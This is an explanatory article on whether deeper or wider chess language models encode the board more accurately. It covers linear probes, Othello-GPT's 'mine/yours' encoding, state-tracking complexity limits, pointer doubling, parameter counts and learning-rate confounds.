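# Does Model Scale Improve Internal World Models? Evidence from Chess Language Models of Different Width and Depth

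## The question, and the background it needs

A chess language model is a neural network of the same general kind that underlies chatbots, trained only on written records of chess games, to predict how each record continues. Researchers have found that the numbers the network computes while making these predictions come to encode the position on the board, although the training data never includes the board itself. A simple classifier given only those numbers can identify what is on almost every square.

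The question is whether a larger model encodes the position more accurately and, if so, which aspect of its size is responsible. A model can be made deeper, with more layers of computation, or wider, with a longer list of numbers passed from each layer to the next. Both changes also add computation and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and both may make the position easier or harder for the classifier to read. A higher score for the larger model therefore doesn't, on its own, identify the cause.

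The question comes from a wider dispute about language models, described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). A network that predicts text well may have memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, or it may compute something like the process that produced the text. The difference matters in practice because correlations can break down when the data change.

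### Learning from transcripts alone

The network reads text in units called tokens. During training, it receives the start of a game transcript and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network this way on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The parameters started at random values, and the network did not receive the rules of chess.

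The design deliberately withholds the board and gives the network only a list of moves, so the network has to construct any internal encoding of the board during training. Such an encoding would be unsurprising in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has the board and the rules built in.

Training also does not directly reward a correct representation of the board. The pressure to form one comes from the difficulty of predicting moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) explain that making a legal move requires inferring whose turn it is, locating all the pieces, choosing one that can move and moving it to a legal square. They trained a 12-layer model on 200,000 games, gave it the starting square of the next move and checked the destination it predicted. The destination was legal in 97.7% of cases. The test positions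 were at least 51 moves into games whose move sequences were not in the training data, so memorised games cannot account for the result. Karvonen also examined 100 games that his model had played and found that all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

### One opening in two notations

Chess language models use two main notations for moves. Karvonen trained on PGN (Portable Game Notation), the common format for storing games. Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI (Universal Chess Interface), which comes from the protocol chess programs use to communicate. The table shows an opening in which both sides advance the king's pawn two squares and White then brings out a knight.

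| | PGN | Source-target UCI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 |
| Tokens in these models | single characters, 13 in all | names of squares, 6 in all |
| Vocabulary | 32 characters | 77 token types |
| Content of the last move | piece type and destination | starting square and destination |

Each notation omits information that has to be worked out from the board position. "Nf3" doesn't identify which knight moved, so one has to know that the knight on g1 can reach f3 and the knight on b1 cannot. UCI's "g1f3" gives both squares but not the piece. To identify the piece now on f3, one has to trace its moves backwards. It came from g1, and no earlier move touched g1, so it is the white knight that starts the game there. If a piece has moved six times, one has to trace all six moves. Castling complicates this because UCI records only the king's move and omits the rook's.

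PGN also marks captures and checks, which UCI does not, and it uses more tokens per move. Comparing a PGN model with a UCI model of a different size therefore mixes the effects of size and notation.

### Depth, width and the residual stream

The networks are transformers, the standard architecture of language models. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The vector then passes through L layers, where L is the model's depth. In each layer, attention heads gather information for each position from only the current and earlier tokens in the transcript. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the vector at each position separately.

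Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, set out in two steps. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then

x′ = x + the sum of the outputs of the attention heads

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token.

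Depth sets how many of these steps the network can run in sequence before it makes its prediction, and width sets how many numbers are available to hold the results. The vector that represents the board must also hold whatever else the network uses to choose a move, and Karvonen found that it held an estimate of the players' skill too. His two models have 8 and 16 layers and both have a width of 512, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues used 12 layers and a width of 768.

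### The linear probe

A linear probe is the simple classifier that reads the board from the residual stream. For square i and layer l, Karvonen defines it as

Pᵢₗ = softmax(Aₗ · Wᵢₗ)

Here Aₗ is the activation vector after layer l, with d entries. Wᵢₗ is a matrix with d rows and 13 columns, one column for each possible state of a square (empty, or occupied by one of six piece types belonging to either player). Multiplying them gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The probe's prediction is the most probable class. Each column of Wᵢₗ is a direction in activation space, and each score measures how far the activation points in that direction.

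Every square has its own matrix at every layer. At a width of 512, each matrix has 6,656 weights, and the 64 matrices for one layer have 425,984 in total. Karvonen fitted these weights on 10,000 games from outside the language model's training data and tested them on another 10,000. The language model stayed unchanged.

The probe is deliberately weak. A powerful classifier could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the position itself, as Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, so its success would reveal little about the network. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Since the board is not a linear function of the moves, an accurate linear probe indicates that the network has already computed much of the position. It is hard to tell how much from a raw score without knowing what simple inputs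 already predict, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*. Models of different widths are also harder to compare because W has d rows, so a wider model gives its probe more weights to fit.

### Othello, and why the labels are "mine" and "yours"

The method was developed on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips every opposing disc that it encloses in a straight line between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer of width 512, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. When they picked one of the four possible first moves and left every game that began with it out of training, the error rate was still only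 0.02%, so the network was not relying on memorized games.

Li and colleagues' linear probes nevertheless did badly at labelling each square black, white or empty. They erred on more than 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for probes on an untrained network with random parameters. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. To check that this encoding affected the network's predictions, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed one changed disc, then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

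Nanda suspected that Othello-GPT had a linear encoding of the board. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even moves. The network was encoding whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and this encoding means it can use the same rules for both, because swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's.

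The first linear probes failed because recovering a disc's colour from the network's encoding requires multiplication. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The network encodes the product m = c × t, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them to get the colour, c = m × t. Across a whole game, the signal for a black disc keeps changing sign and roughly cancels out. A probe can still read empty squares, because emptiness does not depend on whose turn it is. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that found all of those and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

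Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network with two sets of labels. The probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy when squares were labeled black, white or empty, and 99.6% when they were labeled mine, yours or empty. Changing only the labels raised accuracy by almost 25 percentage points, so comparing two studies that label squares differently could easily lead to mistaken conclusions about model size.

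Karvonen applied the relative labels to chess by fitting two groups of 64 probes at each layer, one for White's moves and one for Black's. The side to move is fixed within each group, so "white" and "mine" either always match or always differ, which removes the sign problem.

### What "world model" means

The literature uses the term "world model" in several senses, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. The most ambitious sense comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to learn a compressed representation of an agent's environment over space and time, and a second, smaller network to act using the first. This kind of world model predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions.

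Another sense of "world model" concerns behaviour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines the true world model of chess as the rule that assigns to every sequence of moves its set of valid continuations. A network is "sound" if it always selects a move from that set. Soundness does not depend on how the network chooses the move.

Work with probes uses "world model" in a narrower sense, to mean a network's internal encoding of the state of a domain, such as which piece stands on which square. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this precise in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* by requiring a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps the network's activations to a description of the world. The network need not be able to simulate the effects of actions. Good behaviour is not enough, because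 a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and calling that table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the state directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine the network's output. A probe alone cannot show that a world model is causal, and Balogh and Jelasity found no causal role for the probed board in most of their chess models.

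Chess suits the narrower sense because a list of moves determines the position exactly. A program can replay any game, record the contents of all 64 squares after each move and check the probe's output against them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, relies on the same property. Ordinary text lacks it, since no program can list every fact that a paragraph of a novel implies. Chess is also a harder test than Othello, with 13 possible contents per square instead of three. Public databases hold billions of chess games by human players.

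The state of a chess game includes more than the contents of the 64 squares. The right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, and the right to capture *en passant* depends on the move just played. Two identical boards can therefore allow different legal moves, and a probe that labels every square correctly would not detect the difference.

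## Why more layers or wider layers might help: the theory

To work out the board position from a list of moves, a network has to connect each piece to the square where it started, and some pieces have moved many times. The main theoretical argument for depth is that the connections along one piece's path depend on each other, so the network may have to make them one after another, in successive layers. The argument for width is that the network has to follow many pieces at once.

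### Tracing one knight

Suppose White's knight from g1 makes eight moves during a game, with other pieces moving in between. In UCI, the knight's moves are g1f3, f3e5, e5c4, c4e3, e3f5, f5g3, g3h5 and h5f4. To find out what is on f4, we look for the latest move that ended there, h5f4. It doesn't name a piece, so we look for the latest earlier move that ended on h5, which is g3h5, and continue in the same way. After eight look-backs, one for each move, we reach g1, where no earlier move ended. A white knight starts the game on g1, so the piece on f4 is a white knight.

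A single attention head can perform a look-back by comparing the vector at the current token with the vectors at earlier tokens and copying information from the best match. The result goes into the residual stream, where only later layers can use it. A network that makes one look-back per layer therefore needs k layers to trace a piece that has moved k times. An 8-layer network would need all its layers to trace a knight that has moved eight times, and would have none left for choosing a move.

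A transformer cannot simply keep a finished board and change two squares after each move, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the board is complete after layer 5 at one move, layer 5 at the next move cannot use it. Layer 6 can use it and add the new move, but the move after that cannot be added before layer 7. Updating the board this way takes one layer for every move in the game, whichever piece moves.

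Pointer doubling, a standard technique in parallel computing, needs far fewer layers. The network performs a look-back for every move in the transcript at once. After one layer, the vector at h5f4 records that its piece came from g3 by way of h5, and the vector at f5g3 records that the same piece had come from e3. The second layer joins these records, so the vector at h5f4 reaches back four moves, to e3. By then the vector at c4e3 also reaches back four moves, to g1, so a third layer can join the two and trace the piece at f4 back eight moves, to g1. The table follows the vector at h5f4 under both methods.

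| Layers used | Earliest square found, one step at a time | Earliest square found, by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h5 | h5 |
| 1 | g3 | g3 |
| 2 | f5 | e3 |
| 3 | e3 | g1 |
| 7 | g1 | g1 |

Finding h5f4 takes one more look-back, which brings the total to eight layers one step at a time, or four by doubling. In general, tracing k moves takes k layers one step at a time, or about log₂(k) by doubling. The doubled records have to include the time of each move as well as the square, because another piece may have landed on g3 after the knight left. A search for the latest arrival on g3 would then follow the wrong piece.

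How much a deeper model should gain depends on how it traces a piece's moves. If it looks back one move per layer, it should keep improving on pieces that have moved many times as it gets deeper. If it doubles the number of moves it covers with each layer, eight layers can already cover 128 moves by a single piece, and eight more would add almost nothing.

### What changes in PGN

In PGN the knight's last move is "Nf4", and the N shows that a knight landed on f4. The hard part is finding the square it left, which the network has to mark as empty. Sometimes the way the piece moves is enough to identify that square, as it was for "Nf3" in the opening shown earlier.

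Other cases depend on the rest of the board. With white rooks on a1 and f1, "Rd1" means the f1 rook if a bishop on c1 still blocks the a1 rook. PGN adds an extra letter only when two pieces could both legally make the move. If one of two knights cannot move without exposing its king, the transcript omits the letter, and anyone reconstructing the game has to work out which knight can move. PGN shortens the chain of look-backs, but each decision about which square a piece left may depend on having several other squares right already. A wrong decision keeps a piece on a square it no longer occupies, which can cause later errors.

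### The limit on a network of fixed depth

Theorists have studied what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute on inputs of any length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats chess as a case of state tracking, in which a text lists updates to a small world and the task is to find its final state. One easy example is a light switch, whose final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a network can count the flips without following them in order. A hard example is a row of five balls that someone keeps swapping in pairs. Finding where ball 5 ends up requires taking the order of the swaps into account, and nobody knows a way to reduce the problem to counting.

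Complexity theorists use circuits to make this distinction precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether the number of inputs that are on reaches a threshold. The class NC¹ allows only simple gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are the same. Most researchers believe they differ, but no one has proved it.

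Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal then encode the five-ball problem in chess. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, one moves a8–a7–c7–c8 and the other c8–c6–a6–a8, while White's king moves back and forth between a1 and b1. Each swap takes twelve half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), so any list of swaps can be written as a list of legal chess moves. Whether the rook ends on a8 gives the answer for the corresponding ball. A network that could track every UCI game could therefore solve the five-ball problem, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot do if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

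The result assumes that the input includes the starting board, that games can be arbitrarily long, and that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the game's length. The proof also ignores draws, which matters a lot for chess because the official rules end a game after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. That leaves room for only twelve swaps.

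The proof also depends on the notation. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make the tracking easier. In UCI, the move a8a7 looks the same whether a rook or a queen makes it. PGN would write it as "Ra7" or "Qa7", and since Black has only one rook in their construction, the last move with an R would give the rook's position directly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Karvonen's models, which read PGN.

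*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels. At the first level, a variable keeps the value it first receives. At the second, new values can replace old ones, and at the third, a new value can depend on existing ones. The fourth covers all tracking with finitely many states. The part of a PGN move that puts a knight on f3 resembles the second level, since it overwrites the square. A UCI move copies whatever is on g1 to f3, so it depends on the existing board, and the five-ball construction puts UCI chess as a whole at the fourth level. The paper also proves that some second-level problems fall outside the class on which theorists expect transformers to keep working beyond their training lengths.

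### How much depth is enough

A fixed number of layers cannot serve every length, but a slowly growing number can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language on inputs of length n with

L = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check one symbol at a time. The five-ball problem fits this description. So does the chess board in principle, since it has finitely many possible states, though far too many for a network to list.

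With one symbol per half-move, a game of 40 moves by each player has n = 80, and the formula gives 33 layers. By the same formula, Karvonen's 16-layer model is guaranteed to have enough layers for only four half-moves, and his 8-layer model for only one. Probes still read most of the board from such models. This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives a number of layers that is always sufficient, even for the hardest regular languages with perfect accuracy. An easier task can need far fewer.

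Width cannot replace depth in this setting. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Solving the five-ball problem at every length would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial, which soon becomes impractical.

They also tested whether training follows the theory. Their task uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network has to give the combined result after each one. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. Another had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each model, Merrill and Sabharwal found the latest position in the sequence at which accuracy was still at least 95%, then kept the best result among several training runs of the same shape. With n for that position, the fitted relationships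 were

L = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, at a width of 512

n = 7.2 log₂ d − 41.7, at a depth of 6

Both formulas give about 23 steps for the 6-layer model of width 512. Doubling its width raises this to about 30, doubling its depth raises it to about 55, and increasing its depth to 24 layers raises it to about 313. For 8 and 16 layers, the two depths in Karvonen's comparison, the depth formula gives about 31 and 99 steps. These figures strongly favor depth for this task, although neither series kept the number of parameters constant.

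Tracking pieces in chess should be easier than tracking the five objects. Each rearrangement of the objects can move all of them, so one error usually ruins everything after it, whereas a chess move changes two squares in most cases and never more than four. The number of steps needed to trace a piece is the number of times it has moved, which is much smaller than the number of half-moves in the game. A pawn, for example, needs at most six moves to reach the far side of the board. If depth helps a model trace chess pieces, it should help most with those that have moved the most times, such as a king that has crossed the board in an endgame.

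### What trained networks compute

A trained transformer may not use doubling, even though a proof shows that some transformer could. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models they had trained on rearrangements of a few objects. They worked out what a linear probe for the current state should find after each layer if the network used a given method, and compared this with what the probes found.

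If a network composes the moves one at a time, the probe should be able to read the first l of T states after layer l, so the readable share of the sequence should rise steadily with depth. If the network instead merges neighbouring stretches of moves, each layer doubles the length it has covered, and the readable share should be about 2ˡ/T. A shortcut that works in a constant number of layers would make the whole sequence readable at the same layer. Li, Guo and Andreas also replaced activations from one input with activations from another to find which activations the output depended on.

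The models used the merging method, which theorists call an associative scan. Some also computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements before the merging is complete. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step updating or of a complete shortcut across model sizes, architectures and types of pretraining. This favours the doubling half of the table over the one-step half, at least for a task where every training example requires exact tracking.

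Merging saves layers but requires each vector to hold more information. A vector that represents a stretch in the middle of a game has to hold the effect of that stretch on any board, because the board at the start of the stretch isn't available yet. For ordinary chess moves, this means recording for each of the 64 squares which square its contents came from, or that it is now empty. That makes 65 possibilities per square, compared with 13 for the board itself. Castling complicates this, because e1g1 also moves a rook if the piece on e1 is a king. A narrow network might not have room for such records and have to trace separate pieces or use approximate rules instead. Depth and width would then increase each other's benefit, and an experiment that varied only one of them could underestimate both.

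*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) studies a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games and proposes an algorithm for how the model computes the board state. Such an algorithm can connect size to accuracy more directly than a probe score can, because it identifies the operations that use up layers. However, the letters in PGN already identify the pieces, so the proposal cannot show whether a UCI model traces pieces by doubling.

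### What width offers

Tracking a chess game also requires many short computations in parallel. A position can contain 32 pieces, and the probe reads all 64 squares from the vector at a single token, so the network has to gather the results of up to 32 traces in that vector. Merrill and Sabharwal allow that width may matter more than depth for problems that split easily into parallel parts or require a lot of stored knowledge. Both descriptions fit human chess games, which contain many familiar openings and common arrangements of pieces.

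A linear probe has more free scores for the board than a model of width 512 has activations, but this does not necessarily mean that Karvonen's models are too narrow for a perfect probe, or that accuracy should jump once the width reaches 768. The probe gives each square 13 scores, but adding the same number to all 13 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only 12 of them are free. For the whole board that makes 64 × 12 = 768 free scores. Every score is a weighted sum of the same d activations, so the matrix that produces the scores has a rank of at most d. With d = 512, at most 512 of the scores can vary independently.

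The conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe only has to score the right label highest, which it can do without setting a square's 12 scores independently. Two activations per square are enough. If the 13 labels are evenly spaced around a circle, the two activations can point to the correct one, and the probe can score each label by how closely they point towards it. The correct label then always scores highest, so 128 dimensions are enough for the whole board. The rules of chess reduce the number needed further, since at least 32 squares are empty in every position and each side has exactly one king.

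*Chess-World-Model* shows that strong accuracy is possible well below the supposed minimum width of 768. Its models range in width from 128 to 512 and learn to output the board directly, with 13 scores for each square. Their accuracy on real games largely levelled off by a width of 384, half the supposed minimum. The wider models also had more layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

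Squeezing the board into fewer dimensions leaves a smaller margin for error. On the circle, the correct label scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.89, so a small disturbance can change which label scores highest. If every label had its own perpendicular direction, the wrong labels would score 0. Extra width lets a network move towards that arrangement and keep its representation of the board more separate from its other calculations.

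We can roughly estimate the effect by assigning a random direction to each of the 832 combinations of square and label, adding the 64 that describe a position, and scoring each label by how far the sum points in its direction. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so every square adds some noise to the others. At a width of 512, any particular wrong label outscores the right one about 2.2% of the time. At 1,024, this falls to about 0.2%. Real error rates should be lower, because a trained network can learn directions that overlap less than random ones and a fitted probe can cancel part of the remaining overlap. The example still shows how a wider model could get a higher probe score without tracking the game any better, just because its directions overlap less.

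### Short games and learned solutions

The theorems describe what happens as sequences grow without limit, but chess games have limited length. For any maximum length, some transformer of fixed depth can track every game up to that length, so the theorems cannot show that 8 layers are too few for games between people. The theorems also require every answer to be exact, whereas per-square accuracy gives credit for each correct square, including the many that are easy to guess. A network can therefore score well while misplacing the few pieces that have moved most often.

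Training can also fall short of what an architecture allows. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on another set of 60 rearrangements, simple enough for constant-depth circuits, and the models still needed more layers for longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from token to token, needed only one layer. Either transformers cannot express the constant-depth solution, or training has difficulty finding it. Chess training puts even less pressure on a model to find an exact method, because the model can make many good predictions of the next move with part of the board wrong.

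*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* analyzes the Othello network as a collection of many small rules. Its readers disagreed about what such a collection implies about model size. One thought it might be close to the best method available to that architecture. Another suspected that the network had missed the underlying algorithm because it was wide and shallow, and proposed training a narrower one. Testing this hypothesis about the ratio of depth to width requires models of different shapes trained on the same games.

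Such a test also needs several training runs of each shape. Li, Guo and Andreas found that chance largely determined whether a model learned plain merging or the version with the even-or-odd check, and that the version with the check was often less reliable on long sequences. If chess models vary in the same way, comparing one small model with one large one may partly measure which method each happened to learn.

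## What changes along with width and depth

Changing a model's depth or width also changes other properties, such as its number of parameters. We need to know what these are to tell whether depth or width is responsible for a higher probe score.

### Counting the parameters

Almost all of a transformer's parameters are in the matrices inside its layers. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) adds them up for a layer of width d. Attention has three d-by-d matrices, which produce the vectors that the heads compare and copy, and a fourth that combines the heads' results before they enter the residual stream. That makes 4d² parameters. The MLP normally expands the vector to 4d numbers and then shrinks it back to d, which takes another 4d² parameters each way. The whole layer has 12d², and the model has

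N ≈ 12 · L · d²

This count drops a few small terms and leaves out the embeddings, the stored vectors for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the transcript. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) excluded embeddings in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* because counting them made performance seem to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on total size. Models of different depths followed a single trend once embeddings were excluded. The choice matters less for chess models, which have tiny vocabularies. Karvonen's models take transcripts of up to 1,023 characters, with 32 possible characters, so at a width of 512 their embeddings need only about 540,000 parameters.

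Kaplan and colleagues also estimate the computation needed to process one token, in additions and multiplications:

C ≈ 2N + 2 · L · n · d

The first term comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in. The second is the computation needed to compare the current token with the n tokens in the transcript, which happens in every layer but uses no parameters. The table shows the results of both formulas for six shapes, with n = 1,023. Karvonen trained the shapes in the first two rows.

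| Layers × width | Parameters (millions) | L · d | Operations per token (millions) | Weights in one layer's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 25.2 | 4,096 | 58.7 | 425,984 |
| 16 × 512 | 50.3 | 8,192 | 117.4 | 425,984 |
| 24 × 512 | 75.5 | 12,288 | 176.1 | 425,984 |
| 36 × 512 | 113.2 | 18,432 | 264.2 | 425,984 |
| 16 × 768 | 113.2 | 12,288 | 251.6 | 638,976 |
| 16 × 1024 | 201.3 | 16,384 | 436.2 | 851,968 |

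The 36 × 512 and 16 × 768 models both have exactly 113,246,208 parameters by this formula. The first has 36/16 = 2.25 times as many layers, while the second is 1.5 times as wide and so has 1.5² = 2.25 times as many parameters per layer. Comparing them is a convenient way to test whether depth or width helps more when the number of parameters is fixed.

At the full transcript length, the deep model uses about 5% more computation per token than the wide model. The difference comes from attention, which scales with L · d, a product 1.5 times as large in the deep model. Attention takes 37.7 million operations per token in the deep model and 25.1 million in the wide one, while the weight matrices take 226.5 million in both.

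### What more layers bring with them

Going from 8 to 16 layers at a width of 512 doubles both the parameters and the computation. If the deeper model encodes the board better, the reason may be its longer chain of steps, which would fit the argument about tracing pieces. But the model could also be using the extra 25 million parameters to store more openings and familiar arrangements of pieces.

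Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, which gives a deeper model more chances at a high score. Suppose all layers were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent random error of typical size s. The best of 8 scores would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.4s on average, the best of 16 by 1.8s and the best of 36 by 2.1s. Karvonen's 10,000 test games should make s very small, so this can't account for much in his comparison, but it could matter in a study with a hundred test games. A deeper model also offers more finely spaced places to probe. If the board is easiest to decode three-eighths of the way through the computation, a probe can read it at that point in an 8-layer model but not in a 4-layer one.

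Layer numbers also stop being comparable when depth changes. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model, a relative depth of 0.75 in both. Layer 6 of the 16-layer model is at a relative depth of only 0.375, so relative depth is the fairer scale for comparing how well two models encode the board. However, it doesn't show the number of steps, and layer 12 comes after twice as many as layer 6. Plotting against layer number is still useful for testing whether tracking the board takes a fixed number of steps. If it does, both models should finish at about the same layer.

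### What wider layers bring with them

Increasing a model's width adds many more parameters than increasing its depth by the same factor, because the parameter count grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width of a 16-layer model from 512 to 1,024 quadruples its parameters from 50.3 to 201.3 million, while doubling its depth would only double them.

Widening a model also changes the number or size of its attention heads. Karvonen's models have 8 heads per layer, and each works with 64 of the 512 dimensions. A model with a width of 1,024 could have 16 heads of 64 dimensions or 8 heads of 128. With 16 heads, each layer can compute twice as many attention patterns at once, which might help the model track many pieces in parallel. With 8 larger heads, each head can compare tokens using more detailed information. The measured effect of width could differ between the two designs, so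 readers can't tell which change a study tested if it doesn't report the number of heads.

Width also changes the size of the probe. A linear probe for the whole board has 64 × 13 × d = 832d weights for each layer it reads, where d is the width, so doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 doubles the weights from 425,984 to 851,968. The larger probe may score higher because it can combine more numbers, but fitting more weights to the same training games can make it less accurate on new ones. Depth causes neither problem, because a probe is the same size at layer 30 as at layer 3. Fitting every probe on vectors compressed to the same length would remove the difference in size.

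### Settings that suit one size better than another

The best learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, can depend on a model's width and depth. Karvonen used the same schedule for both of his models, with the rate falling from a maximum of 0.0003 to a tenth of that. Identical settings therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison.

A wider model needs a smaller learning rate to move its outputs by the same amount. Under Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient. Each output of a layer is a sum over d inputs, where d is the width, so if the weight changes all push the sum in the same direction, the output moves by an amount proportional to d. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that without a rule for adjusting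 the rate, researchers would have to search for the best one again at each width. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, avoids this search by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width and scaling their starting weights to match. Researchers can then tune a small, narrow model and use its settings for a wide one.

μP in its original form doesn't solve the problem for depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained models with 2 to 128 layers. Under both the standard rules and μP, the best learning rate moved as they added layers, and models that kept the rate chosen for 2 layers did not improve consistently with depth. Their alternative, CompleteP, shrinks what each layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to 1/L and adjusts several other settings. With those rules the best rate stayed nearly constant and deeper models consistently reached a lower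 loss, meaning that they predicted the next token better. Dey and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of shape put deep models at a disadvantage because their settings suited shallow ones.

Such rules have limits at the scale of chess models. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), reusing the best learning rate from a model with 58 million parameters reduced performance a little, while the best rate had roughly stabilised by 136 million. Most of the shapes in the table are smaller than that. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP transfer works mainly early in training, and that making it last longer requires changes to weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026)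 treats width as well understood for Adam and studies depth for a newer family of optimisers.

Searching directly for the best learning rate is practical for small chess models. Karvonen's 25-million-parameter model took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, so trying five rates at full length would take 360 hours. The search may also matter less for models trained as long as his. Dey and colleagues found that the choice of rate mattered much less with 20 training tokens per parameter than with fewer, though they had also changed the batch size and weight decay. Karvonen's 16-layer model processed more than 1,000 characters per parameter, counting repeats. His comparison would understate the benefit of depth if his learning rate favoured the smaller model, and overstate it if the rate favoured the larger one.

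### Training time, data and chance

Karvonen trained both models for 600,000 steps, using 100 transcripts of 1,023 characters per step. That is 61.4 billion characters, or more than nine passes through his 6.5 billion characters of games. The larger model used twice as much computation on the same data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps. If training stops while both models are still improving, part of the gap between them may reflect how quickly they learn and might shrink with more training.

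More parameters can even make predictions worse when data are scarce. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained transformers to predict what happens next in 26 Atari games, which makes them world models in the reinforcement-learning sense. The models all had a width of 512 but came in seven depths, from 2 to 96 layers (about 6 to 300 million parameters), and each trained on 100,000 steps of play from one game. Every result in the main comparison averages eight training runs.

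Deeper models predicted held-out data better in 12 of the games and worse in 6. In another 6, a shallow model did as well as the rest. The remaining two, *Pong* and *Qbert*, followed a less obvious pattern. In *Pong*, error fell as depth increased from 2 to 8 layers, rose from 12 to 48, and was lowest at 96. The apparent effect of depth therefore depends on which models are compared, since the 48-layer model did worse than the 8-layer one and the 96-layer model did better.

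Kim attributes the losses to overfitting, in which a model fits details of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. The 96-layer models had almost no error on their training data in any game, so training itself had not failed. All depths used the same learning rate, so the deepest models might have generalised better with a different one. The variety of the data mattered as well as its quantity. When models were trained on *Amidar* alone, error rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers. When Kim replaced half of the *Amidar* data with play from *Assault*, keeping the total the same, error on *Amidar* kept falling up to 48 layers.

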